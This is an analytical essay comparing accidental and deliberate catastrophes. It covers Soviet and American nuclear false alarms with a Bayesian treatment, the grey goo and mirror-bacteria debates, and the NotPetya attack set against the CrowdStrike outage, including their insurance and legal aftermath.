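Petrov relied partly on a guess about the enemy. Briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, so an attack with only five missiles made little sense. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because, according to Physics Today, radar would have picked up the missiles only minutes later.

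Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives good reasons to think that the press overstated the danger when it called Petrov the man who saved the world. The computer had apparently sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, and officers at several higher command centres would have assessed it. Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order until the country's leaders had issued a preliminary command. Even then, the leaders were expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

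*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, is harsher, pointing out that Petrov gave varying accounts of the night. In some interviews he said that the operators watching the satellite's pictures helped him decide, and in others that he was not allowed to use what they saw. Even if both objections hold, he correctly reported the alarm as false at a time when senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm.

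### How much an alarm should worry anyone

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why that fear mattered. Let *a* be the chance of an attack in a given hour and *f* the chance of a false alarm in the same hour. If the system never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm means an attack is very nearly

*a* / (*a* + *f*).

Suppose the chance of an attack in quiet times is 1 in 10 million an hour, and false alarms come once in 10,000 hours. On average, 10 million hours would bring one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real. Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000 an hour, while the equipment works as well as before. Real and false alarms would then be equally common, so an alarm that looks the same on the screen would be real about half the time.

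A second sensor helps in both situations. If the radars miss only one real attack in 100 and they detect nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 100.

| | Before the alarm, per hour | After the alarm | If the radars then show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet times | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |

The rate of false alarms is realistic, though the chances of attack are invented. According to Hart and Goldwater, four alarms in the 18 months to June 1980 led to a call with senior commanders. Faults inside the warning system caused two of them, about one every 6,600 hours. Lesser scares were much more common. In 1979, duty officers held 78 calls about possible threats, roughly one every 112 hours. At that rate, only about one alarm in 90 would mean an attack, even in the imaginary crisis.

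The officers of 1979 and 1980 were therefore right to suspect a fault first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that low tension between the superpowers helped the officers doubt the warning in November 1979. In a crisis, they would have had much better reason to believe the same warning.

The formula also assumes that false alarms are accidents unrelated to the enemy's plans. An adversary could set off a few on purpose so that officers would dismiss the real attack when it came. Dismissing an attack because it looks odd helps guard against a faulty chip, but it also gives an enemy a reason to make a real attack look odd. An enemy who knew that Petrov doubted an attack of only five missiles could open with five. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry when they asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real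 attack that followed stray data. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms would not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authorities order their use, and never otherwise. This is known as the always/never problem. Measures that serve one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. A satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch will also detect other sources of heat. For bombers to escape a surprise attack, their crews must react before anyone has checked the warning.

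SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 it kept them on the ground. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained that their crews therefore had to get ready on any warning, even one that might later seem unlikely. So starting the engines on June 3 was a deliberate precaution that SAC could reverse, whereas nobody can call back a ballistic missile. A country that fears losing its missiles on the ground may still want to launch them on warning, before the first explosion, which leaves only minutes to find a fault.

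Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Podvig cites a document in which the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country that can accept such losses can wait before launching its missiles. The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

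One side's precautions can also look to the other like preparations for war, so a false alarm in one country can raise the other's estimate of the chance of attack. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, causing a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

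Two films of 1964 had already dramatised how an unauthorised nuclear attack could begin. In *Fail Safe*, a machine fault sends American bombers to attack Moscow, while in *Dr. Strangelove* a mad general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The two dangers need different defences, because withholding the attack code would stop the general but not a machine that transmitted it by mistake. *Dr. Strangelove* ends with a Soviet doomsday machine responding automatically to the attack, so a deliberate act sets off a process that nobody can stop.

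The National Security Archive compares this device with Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in case an attack killed its leaders. If the leaders were out of contact and nuclear bombs were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to Podvig, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode but never put it into operation.

### Would the checks hold again?

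Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that nuclear accidents are hard to rule out even when everyone wants to prevent them. He treated the American alarms as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Such parts interact in ways that nobody planned, and one failure can lead to the next before anyone understands what is happening. For example, NORAD sent the stream of test messages to make the warning system more reliable, but those messages carried the false reports of missiles.

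Sagan also thought that luck played a part. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations with Moscow had been worse, commanders might have launched bombers or gone further. Such a coincidence was quite possible. Eleven weeks before the chip set off its half-hour alarm, on March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the warning system calculated that one might land in the United States.

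He also complained that officials blamed a chip or a tape and learned too little about the system's design. The record partly supports him. When Hartinger wrote in March 1980 that stringent safeguards would prevent a repeat of the November alarm, test data had already been mistaken for real data twice more that month. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that a computer treated a simulated target as real on March 5, and that an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly the next day. Staff recognised both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. A few years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported to Congress that false events were still occurring.

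Defenders of the system reply that the checks worked every time. Odom and colleagues passed on Brown's assurance to Carter that the system corrects errors "before they cascade in a dangerous way". In June 1980, Brown went further, saying there was no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war.

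Three good outcomes are weak evidence by themselves. If each alarm had carried a one-in-five chance of war, all three would still have ended peacefully about half the time. The defenders have a better argument, which is that war would have required several things to go wrong together: the sensors agreeing with the screens, officers at different command posts believing them, and political leaders ordering a launch within minutes.

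Those barriers are fairly independent in calm periods but less so in a crisis, when fear of an attack makes everyone in the chain more likely to believe the same false warning. Brown's confidence was therefore reasonable for the alarms he had seen, but "no chance" was too strong a claim for a crisis.

The Soviet habit of waiting for explosions before retaliating offered protection even if everyone believed the alarm, but Russia may be moving away from it. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to respond to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 it extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects the wording may be partly intended to keep opponents uncertain. If Russia started launching on warning, someone would have to catch an error like the one in 1983 before the supposed missiles were due to land.

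## Grey goo: from laboratory accident to weapon, 1986 to today

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described an accident that, unlike a nuclear false alarm, would need no further human action to become a catastrophe. The book introduced many readers to nanotechnology, which Drexler imagined as machines that build products atom by atom. The main machine he described was the assembler, a box smaller than a living cell with a robot arm that follows instructions on a tape to put molecules in place. An assembler that could build another assembler and copy the tape would be a replicator.

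Drexler worried about replicators that could feed on natural materials. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts came to call this danger grey goo.

### Thirty-six doublings

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's calculation of how fast replicators could multiply. He assumed that a replicator contains a billion atoms and can place a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy also builds copies, so the total doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion replicators, compared with the 36 copies that the first machine could make alone.

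If the machines consisted mostly of carbon, all 69 billion would weigh about 1.4 milligrams and might go unnoticed. About eight hours later, they would weigh a ton. Destroying 99.9% of them at that point would delay their growth by less than three hours, because the survivors would need only ten doublings to replace the losses. At the same rate, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

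The replicators in Drexler's example would run out of food long before they could bury the planet. They float in a bottle of prepared chemicals and have to stop when the bottle is empty. Each takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, which Drexler noted is about how long a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions. Bacteria have been doubling for billions of years without burying the planet, because they run short of food, viruses kill them and other microbes eat them. Grey goo would therefore have to live on almost anything and have nothing to keep it in check, as well as copy itself quickly.

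### A laboratory accident or a lone attacker

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a colleague told him that electronic components made of single molecules had become practical. He reread the book and was dismayed by how much of its chapter on dangers he had forgotten. He responded with an essay in *Wired* magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), in which he wrote that grey goo could result from "a simple laboratory accident".

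Joy was at least as worried about people who might do such a thing on purpose. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and secret information. He thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would eventually require only knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups and even individuals. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a replicator keeps multiplying. Joy thought the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

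Joy also wrote that an attacker need not be suicidal, because the attacker could design the machines to affect only one region or one genetically distinct group of people. This was an answer to the argument, which Torres later made, that few people would want a catastrophe that killed them too.

Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous research, which he called relinquishment. If everybody complied, this would prevent both the accident and the attack. But the people most likely to comply are conscientious researchers, who would at worst have caused an accident. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who wanted the work to continue, similarly argued in *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) that a ban would not stop everyone and would mainly slow the responsible groups that might have developed defences.

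### A factory with rubber feet

By then Drexler had long since stopped treating the accident as the main danger. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he co-wrote, compares a car that runs on petrol with one that forages for fuel in the forest. The foraging car would be harder to design, cost more and break down more often, so nobody builds one. A replicator designed for industry would likewise run on special chemicals. The book argues that its escaping and living in the wild is no more plausible than a car going feral and refuelling itself from tree sap, because machines can crash by accident but don't acquire complicated new abilities that way.

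The book also considers a replicator that can live outdoors and has only a built-in timer to shut it off. If the timer failed, the result would be an accident of a sort. The book compares this to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on a safety catch, where the mistake would be installing the dynamite.

Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, made the argument more fully in a 2004 journal article, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They started with what an engineer would want, a production system that can quickly and cheaply increase its own capacity. Early designs, including Drexler's, had copied biology and used tiny machines that each reproduced. Phoenix and Drexler instead proposed a factory in which many small fabricators stay fixed in place and make parts, which the factory joins into larger products. With enough materials and the right instructions, it could produce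 another factory, so capacity could still double without any free-floating machine copying itself. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, compared the result to a desktop printer with a fan and small rubber feet.

They then asked which abilities such a factory could do without. Freitas quotes a list of what grey goo would need, compiled by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix had co-founded. The factory lacks nearly everything on the list.

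| Ability | Grey goo | Desktop factory |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Travels through the environment | Stays where its owner puts it |
| Shell | Keeps out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light | Works indoors, so its fabricators need no armour |
| Control | Carries a complete plan of itself and a computer to read it | Gets its instructions from outside |
| Metabolism | Turns whatever it finds into usable materials | Runs on prepared chemicals |
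| Fabrication | Builds working copies from those materials | Can build, but stops when somebody unplugs it |

A fault can disable one of a machine's abilities, but it is very unlikely to add several new ones that all work together in a package the size of a bacterium. A runaway replicator would therefore have to be built on purpose. The Center concluded that there was "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident.

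Phoenix and Drexler thought that few people would have much reason to build a dangerous replicator, because it would be very hard to make and hard to control. A factory that can make almost anything can also make ordinary weapons that don't replicate, which would be easier to design and more attractive to governments. They therefore put weapons and arms races at the top of the list of dangers, though they still wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator. In his own article, Drexler included the unintended results of how people choose to use the technology. An arms race could end in a war that neither side wanted, so even his revised list allows for harm without a villain.

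### Would someone build it anyway?

The claim that a fault can't turn a desktop factory into grey goo is convincing. It is less convincing that nobody would build grey goo, because this assumes that people choose efficient designs. Freitas accepted most of the argument but pointed out that people can still build a machine that is inefficient and unnecessary.

His best evidence was computer viruses, which are of no use to most people who write them. He quotes the journalist Clive Thompson, who in 2004 visited an Austrian programmer with a free virus generator on his website. A visitor could name a virus, choose whether it should overwrite every file, and have it ready moments later. According to Thompson, skilled authors often published their code without releasing it. Less skilled young people then released it, often with little idea of how it worked or how far it could spread. This was more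 reckless than planned, and efficiency played no part in it. *Unbounding the Future* had conceded that without regulation somebody would eventually release a dangerous replicator, if only out of spite.

Fear of an attack could also give careful people a reason to build replicators. 4brad's blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* reports a dinner conversation in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil suspected that the move away from replicators was largely political, and thought that defenders would still need them to fight malicious ones. A defensive replicator would have to survive outdoors and multiply at least as fast as its target. It would have most of the abilities that the desktop factory lacks, and a fault in its controls could cause the accident that Phoenix and Drexler had ruled out. Joy had already complained that a defensive shield of nanomachines seemed too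 dangerous to deploy.

Freitas believed a defence was feasible but would take a lot of work. He proposed banning artificial replicators that forage for themselves, allowing safer designs, and watching for people who broke the rules. That seems more sensible than relying on efficiency. The Center's claim of "absolutely no risk" holds only while nobody builds a replicator that can live outdoors, and people might build one for reasons that seem good to them.

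Freitas and Merkle were more relaxed about accidents, which they called the least problematic danger of a new technology. They compared accidents to fires, which people fight with an extinguisher, then with fire engines, then with aircraft. But a fire is visible from the start and goes out when it runs out of fuel. A replicator that lived on ordinary plants would have fuel nearly everywhere, and in Drexler's example it would grow from a milligram to a ton in eight hours.

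### How the accident took over the debate

Drexler included the worst case in his 1986 book because he feared that readers would be too taken with the benefits of nanotechnology to think about the risks. He did not expect swarms of tiny machines to dominate public thinking about the field. Novelists took up the idea. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Michael Crichton based *Prey* (2002) on it, with flying, evolving robots that infect people. Meanwhile, scientists in many unrelated fields had begun to call their work nanotechnology. Drexler complained that efforts to separate those fields from grey goo led to false claims that his machines were impossible. He thought the resulting quarrel hindered research and distracted people from military competition.

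Correcting the story was also difficult. The Foresight Institute announced the 2004 article in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). According to Drexler, an Australian newspaper then reported him as saying that nanotechnology was nothing to fear and, two sentences later, that it might produce powerful weapons.

Asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would have avoided a name as catchy as "grey goo". He thought the scenario would have had a lower profile as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", even though that name points to a culprit. If he was right about the debate, an accident with no villain had drawn attention away from weapons that people would use against each other. Gilbert's theory predicts the opposite. The reaction is better explained by the features that surveys link to dread, such as catastrophe and a lack of control.

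But the evidence is mostly Drexler's own account, and he had an interest in blaming a misunderstanding for his field's troubles. Crichton also made his robots something close to villains, as Wiener might have expected.

### Mirror bacteria

Phoenix and Drexler's reassurance depends on machines being unable to move about, feed themselves or reproduce, all of which bacteria can already do. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Their press release, JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), put the ability to make them at least a decade away.

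Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life, so someone would have to build it.

Immune systems mostly recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shape. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that the viruses that kill most bacteria could not reproduce inside it, and that microbes that normally eat bacteria would struggle to digest it. It would therefore largely escape two of the things that stop ordinary bacteria from taking over.

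Food would still limit a mirror bacterium's growth. Much of what bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for it, so it would probably grow more slowly than its ordinary relatives. But some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and a slow-growing population can still spread if very little kills it. Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that some immune defences would keep working and that nobody can be sure how the rest would respond. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit through which the people who wrote the warning hold meetings about the risk. Their case rests on experiments with mirror molecules and on comparisons with immune disorders and invasive species, which is more evidence than anyone had for grey goo.

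Scientists at first saw mirror life as unusually safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, a 2026 paper, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis had imagined it as a closed system that would not affect other life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars for work towards synthetic mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some of the recipients later signed the warning. They had come to think that the same isolation might leave the rest of nature unable to stop mirror life.

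The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria fear both an accident and an attack. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that it could be devastating if mirror bacteria "unintentionally got out of control". Cooper and Sweere cite a study of roughly 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to dangerous germs, mostly by accident. Health authorities can usually contain such incidents, but a single failure to contain mirror bacteria could let them establish themselves outdoors permanently.

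Engineers could guard against an accident by making mirror bacteria depend on nutrients that exist only in a laboratory. Each additional dependency would make an escaped bacterium less likely to survive by chance, much as a second independent barrier makes an accident less likely in a power plant. But a person who can engineer such a dependency can also remove it. Two people who helped write the warning concluded in Think Global Health in 2025 that mirror bacteria might be made safe but not "robustly secure". They found it hard to imagine why anyone would want such an indiscriminate weapon, but thought that an extremist group trying to cause as much harm as possible might.

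Never building the first mirror organism is a defence against both dangers, and so far scientists have largely agreed to it. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who wrote the warning believe nobody is now trying to. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization explained in February 2026 why mirror life could plausibly be catastrophic. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) used a method they had developed for judging risky experiments on germs. They found that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh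 the benefits, but that individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and might make useful medicines, are worth pursuing.

A voluntary halt guards mainly against accidents, because it binds only the people who agree to it. For now, an attacker would also need enormous resources and expertise. Those requirements will fall as legitimate research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells advances, which is the argument for having laws as well as voluntary commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare for regulation of the key technologies. But somebody has to decide which mirror molecules are too close to a living cell, and *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the near-unanimous opposition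 to it would suggest.

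## NotPetya and CrowdStrike: an attack and a bug compared

Grey goo and mirror bacteria are still hypothetical, but self-spreading software has already cost companies billions of dollars. On June 27, 2017, the program NotPetya ruined computers in at least 64 countries. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Both arrived through trusted software updates and left computers unable to start. NotPetya was an attack and the CrowdStrike outage was caused by a bug, so comparing them can help show what difference intent makes, although they also differ in other ways.

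### An attack through tax software

Companies that did business in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co* (Currier, 2023), an appeals court's opinion in an insurance dispute, describes what happened to one of them, the drug company Merck. By mid-April 2017, attackers had broken into the M.E.Doc developer's systems and could hide a back door in the program's updates. Merck's server in Ukraine automatically checked for new versions and installed the altered ones. When the attackers released NotPetya, it infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000.

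NotPetya scrambled files and displayed a ransom demand, which some victims paid. Paying was useless because the damage was irreversible, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a case study from a US national laboratory.

Britain and then the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too (Fortune, 2018). This is weak evidence of innocence, since the program could easily have spread further than its makers wanted. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations called it "extremely naive" to think the Russians were unaware of that risk. If they knew the risk and mainly wanted to hurt Ukraine, the harm to Merck was reckless rather than intended. NotPetya would then be part attack and part accident, like the nuclear strike in Torres's example that unintentionally causes a nuclear winter.

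### Looking for a 21st value in a list of 20

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an intruder. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash.

Each file is a little like a completed form. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of form with 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first, because the early files had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value.

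The July 19 file required a specific value in that field, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read whatever came next in the computer's memory, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and treated that data as the address of a piece of text. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed. Checking the length of the list first would have prevented the crash.

CrowdStrike had tested the new form several times, but its 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the four files it sent to customers in March and April. Their success didn't show what would happen without one. A separate program checked the July file before its release, but it wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 values. The company seemed to have several safeguards against a faulty file, but they all missed the same problem.

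When an ordinary program makes this mistake, usually only that program crashes. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole machine. That part starts early, and the faulty file was saved on the disk, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Withdrawing it protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. According to BornCity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations*, staff had to restart machines up to 15 times in the hope of downloading a working version, or go to each computer and delete the file by hand.

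The design that made the bug so damaging was meant to stop attackers. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that a security program in the kernel can start before malicious software does and is harder to disable, even for an intruder with administrator privileges. But if the security program fails, the computer has trouble recovering.

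Releasing updates quickly involved a similar trade-off. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It sent the small files, which were meant to keep up with attackers, to all customers at once. A delay could leave customers exposed to a new method of attack, but if a file is faulty, sending it to everyone at once does the most damage. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) concluded that a protective measure had become a "risk aggregator" because so many companies relied on it.

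This supports the claim that a threat model built for attackers can fail against faults, but it does not excuse the lack of testing. Delta Air Lines later argued in court that testing the file on one computer would have revealed the error, as Stempel reported for Reuters. Such a test would hardly have delayed the file's release.

### The damage side by side

| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
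|---|---|---|
| Computers affected | More than 40,000 at Merck alone | About 8.5 million |
| Estimated losses | $10 billion worldwide | $5.4 billion at the largest US companies |
| Time to recover | From about a week to a month at a US hospital group | About 99% of computers with Falcon back online in ten days |

The figure of 8.5 million comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which adds that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft had to estimate the total because it receives crash reports only from customers who choose to send them.

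The White House produced the $10 billion estimate for NotPetya. *Wired* magazine listed losses for six large victims that add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total must have come from others. Even the individual figures are uncertain. *Wired* listed Merck's loss as $870 million, while Zywave, an insurance information company, reports that Merck put it at more than $1.4 billion.

Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages, judged that the CrowdStrike outage had disrupted 124 of 499 large companies and estimated their direct losses with its own financial model. It left out Microsoft, smaller companies and the knock-on effects on other businesses, so the worldwide loss was higher and the two totals are not comparable.

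Losses per computer are more revealing. Even on the lower figure, NotPetya cost Merck about $22,000 for each infected machine. Parametrix's total for the CrowdStrike bug, divided by the 8.5 million computers affected, is about $640 per machine. That average is too low because the total leaves out many victims, but even a worldwide loss ten times as large would come to only about $6,400 per machine.

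NotPetya probably cost more per machine because it destroyed data. The security chief of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, told Dark Reading that the program was designed to destroy online backups. Maersk kept copies of its network directory on about 150 servers, so that any one could replace the others, but NotPetya wiped every server it could reach. Only one copy survived, because a power cut had happened to take its office offline. Dark Reading puts the office in Lagos. In the *Wired* account quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), it was in Ghana, and employees carried the drive to London by way of Nigeria because nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa. Restoring the directory took nine days.

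### Indictments, apologies and lawsuits

Governments treated NotPetya as an offence by a hostile state. The US Treasury sanctioned Russian military intelligence, the GRU, in March 2018, and the European Union did so in July 2020. That October, a US grand jury charged six GRU officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) says that four of them developed parts of NotPetya. The indictment also covers the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The charges remain unproven, and a trial is unlikely because Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens.

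CrowdStrike admitted its mistake. Its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says "We apologize unreservedly", and in September 2024 it sent an executive, Adam Meyers, to apologise to Congress. Meyers stressed that the outage "was not a cyberattack", according to IT Brew (2024). He compared the error to moving a chess piece to a square that didn't exist. CyberScoop reports that the lawmakers were mostly sympathetic.

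By then CrowdStrike had started to release its small update files in stages. It now tries each one on a few computers before sending it to larger groups, and customers can decide when to take it. At a meeting with Microsoft (2024), other security companies discussed how to release updates more safely. An apology and a promise to test more carefully make sense after a bug, but they would have been little comfort from the GRU, because an attacker can look for another way in after a flaw is repaired.

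CrowdStrike's customers were less forgiving than Congress. Delta, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, sued CrowdStrike for more than $500 million. In its complaint, quoted in ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*, Delta alleged that CrowdStrike "cut corners" for its own profit. That accusation gives the accident something like a villain, even though it doesn't require anyone to have wanted the outage. CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that Delta's outdated systems had slowed its recovery, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

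On May 16, 2025, a Georgia judge let part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continue, without deciding who was right. Delta could try to prove gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, and computer trespass, an accusation more often made against hackers. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasises the gross negligence claim, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasises the claims she rejected, including fraud, and says the contract may limit any damages. The US government closed its own investigation into Delta's breakdown in June 2026, as iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported.

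Intent explains only some of these differences. CrowdStrike has assets, contracts with its customers and a presence in the country where those customers sued. Russia denied responsibility, and foreign governments are hard to sue. The two events were also seven years apart, and only NotPetya destroyed data.

A better comparison would be with a CrowdStrike employee who sent out the same faulty file on purpose. The computers would have crashed in the same way, and deleting the file would have repaired them. But the police would presumably have investigated. Customers would also have had good reason to distrust the next update, and testing for honest mistakes would no longer have been enough.

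### Was NotPetya an act of war?

Merck's insurance coverage depended on who had caused the damage and why. The company had 26 property policies against "all risks", including the corruption of data. One clause covered lost business after a computer failure, but only if the failure resulted from a malicious act directed at Merck. A bug like CrowdStrike's would not have met that condition. Another clause excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

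Eight insurers, with about $699 million at stake, relied on the exclusion. Their consultants had concluded that people working for Russia were very probably behind NotPetya. The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm.

The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and the appeal court agreed in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required some kind of military action, so it did not apply to an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian businesses, whether or not a government was behind it. The law firm Kennedys criticised the trial ruling but accepted in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the court had not based it on doubt about who was responsible.

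The appeal court cited a 1922 case about two merchant ships that collided in a wartime convoy. The ships were in convoy because of the war, but bad navigation caused the collision, so the war insurance did not apply. The trial judge had also pointed out that insurers knew about cyberattacks by governments and had not changed their wording.

New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but the parties settled in January 2024, just before the argument was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reports. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in October 2022. Zywave notes that these settlements left the two Merck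 rulings as the only case law, so it remained unclear how other courts would treat such an attack.

The appeal court quoted an earlier explanation that insurers exclude war because its dangers are too great and too hard to predict from ordinary experience. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that a bug can cause insurers some of the same problems. They can usually count on most customers not having a disaster on the same day, but one faulty file can make that assumption wrong as easily as an attack can.

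Insurers' losses from CrowdStrike were limited because their customers bore most of the cost. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. Large companies tend to pay the first part of a loss themselves and buy too little cover for a long outage. The analytics company CyberCube estimated insured losses across the cyber insurance market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

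United Airlines' claim shows how such cover can work. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that the airline calculated a covered loss of $113.7 million and had to bear the first $50 million itself. United says seven insurers paid and one, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million. The airline sued in July 2026. The dispute is about the $20.4 million United spent on stranded passengers, including meals and hotels.

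*Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reports that Homesite has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing. Homesite argues that others have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The dispute is about what United lost and who has already paid for it, whereas Merck's insurers argued about the attacker. But United had bought cyber insurance and Merck was claiming on property policies, so the type of policy may explain this difference as much as whether the harm was intended.

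### Defences against both

| Defence | Against NotPetya | Against the CrowdStrike bug |
|---|---|---|
| Offline backups and spare machines | Would have helped greatly | Spare machines would have helped |
| A mix of operating systems | Would have helped | Would have helped |
| Releasing updates in stages | Only if the attacker struck early | Would have helped greatly |
| Dividing up a company's network | Would have slowed the spread | Little use |
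| Protecting the supplier's update system from intruders | Might have prevented it | No use |
| Testing every field and checking the length of the list | No use | Would have prevented it |

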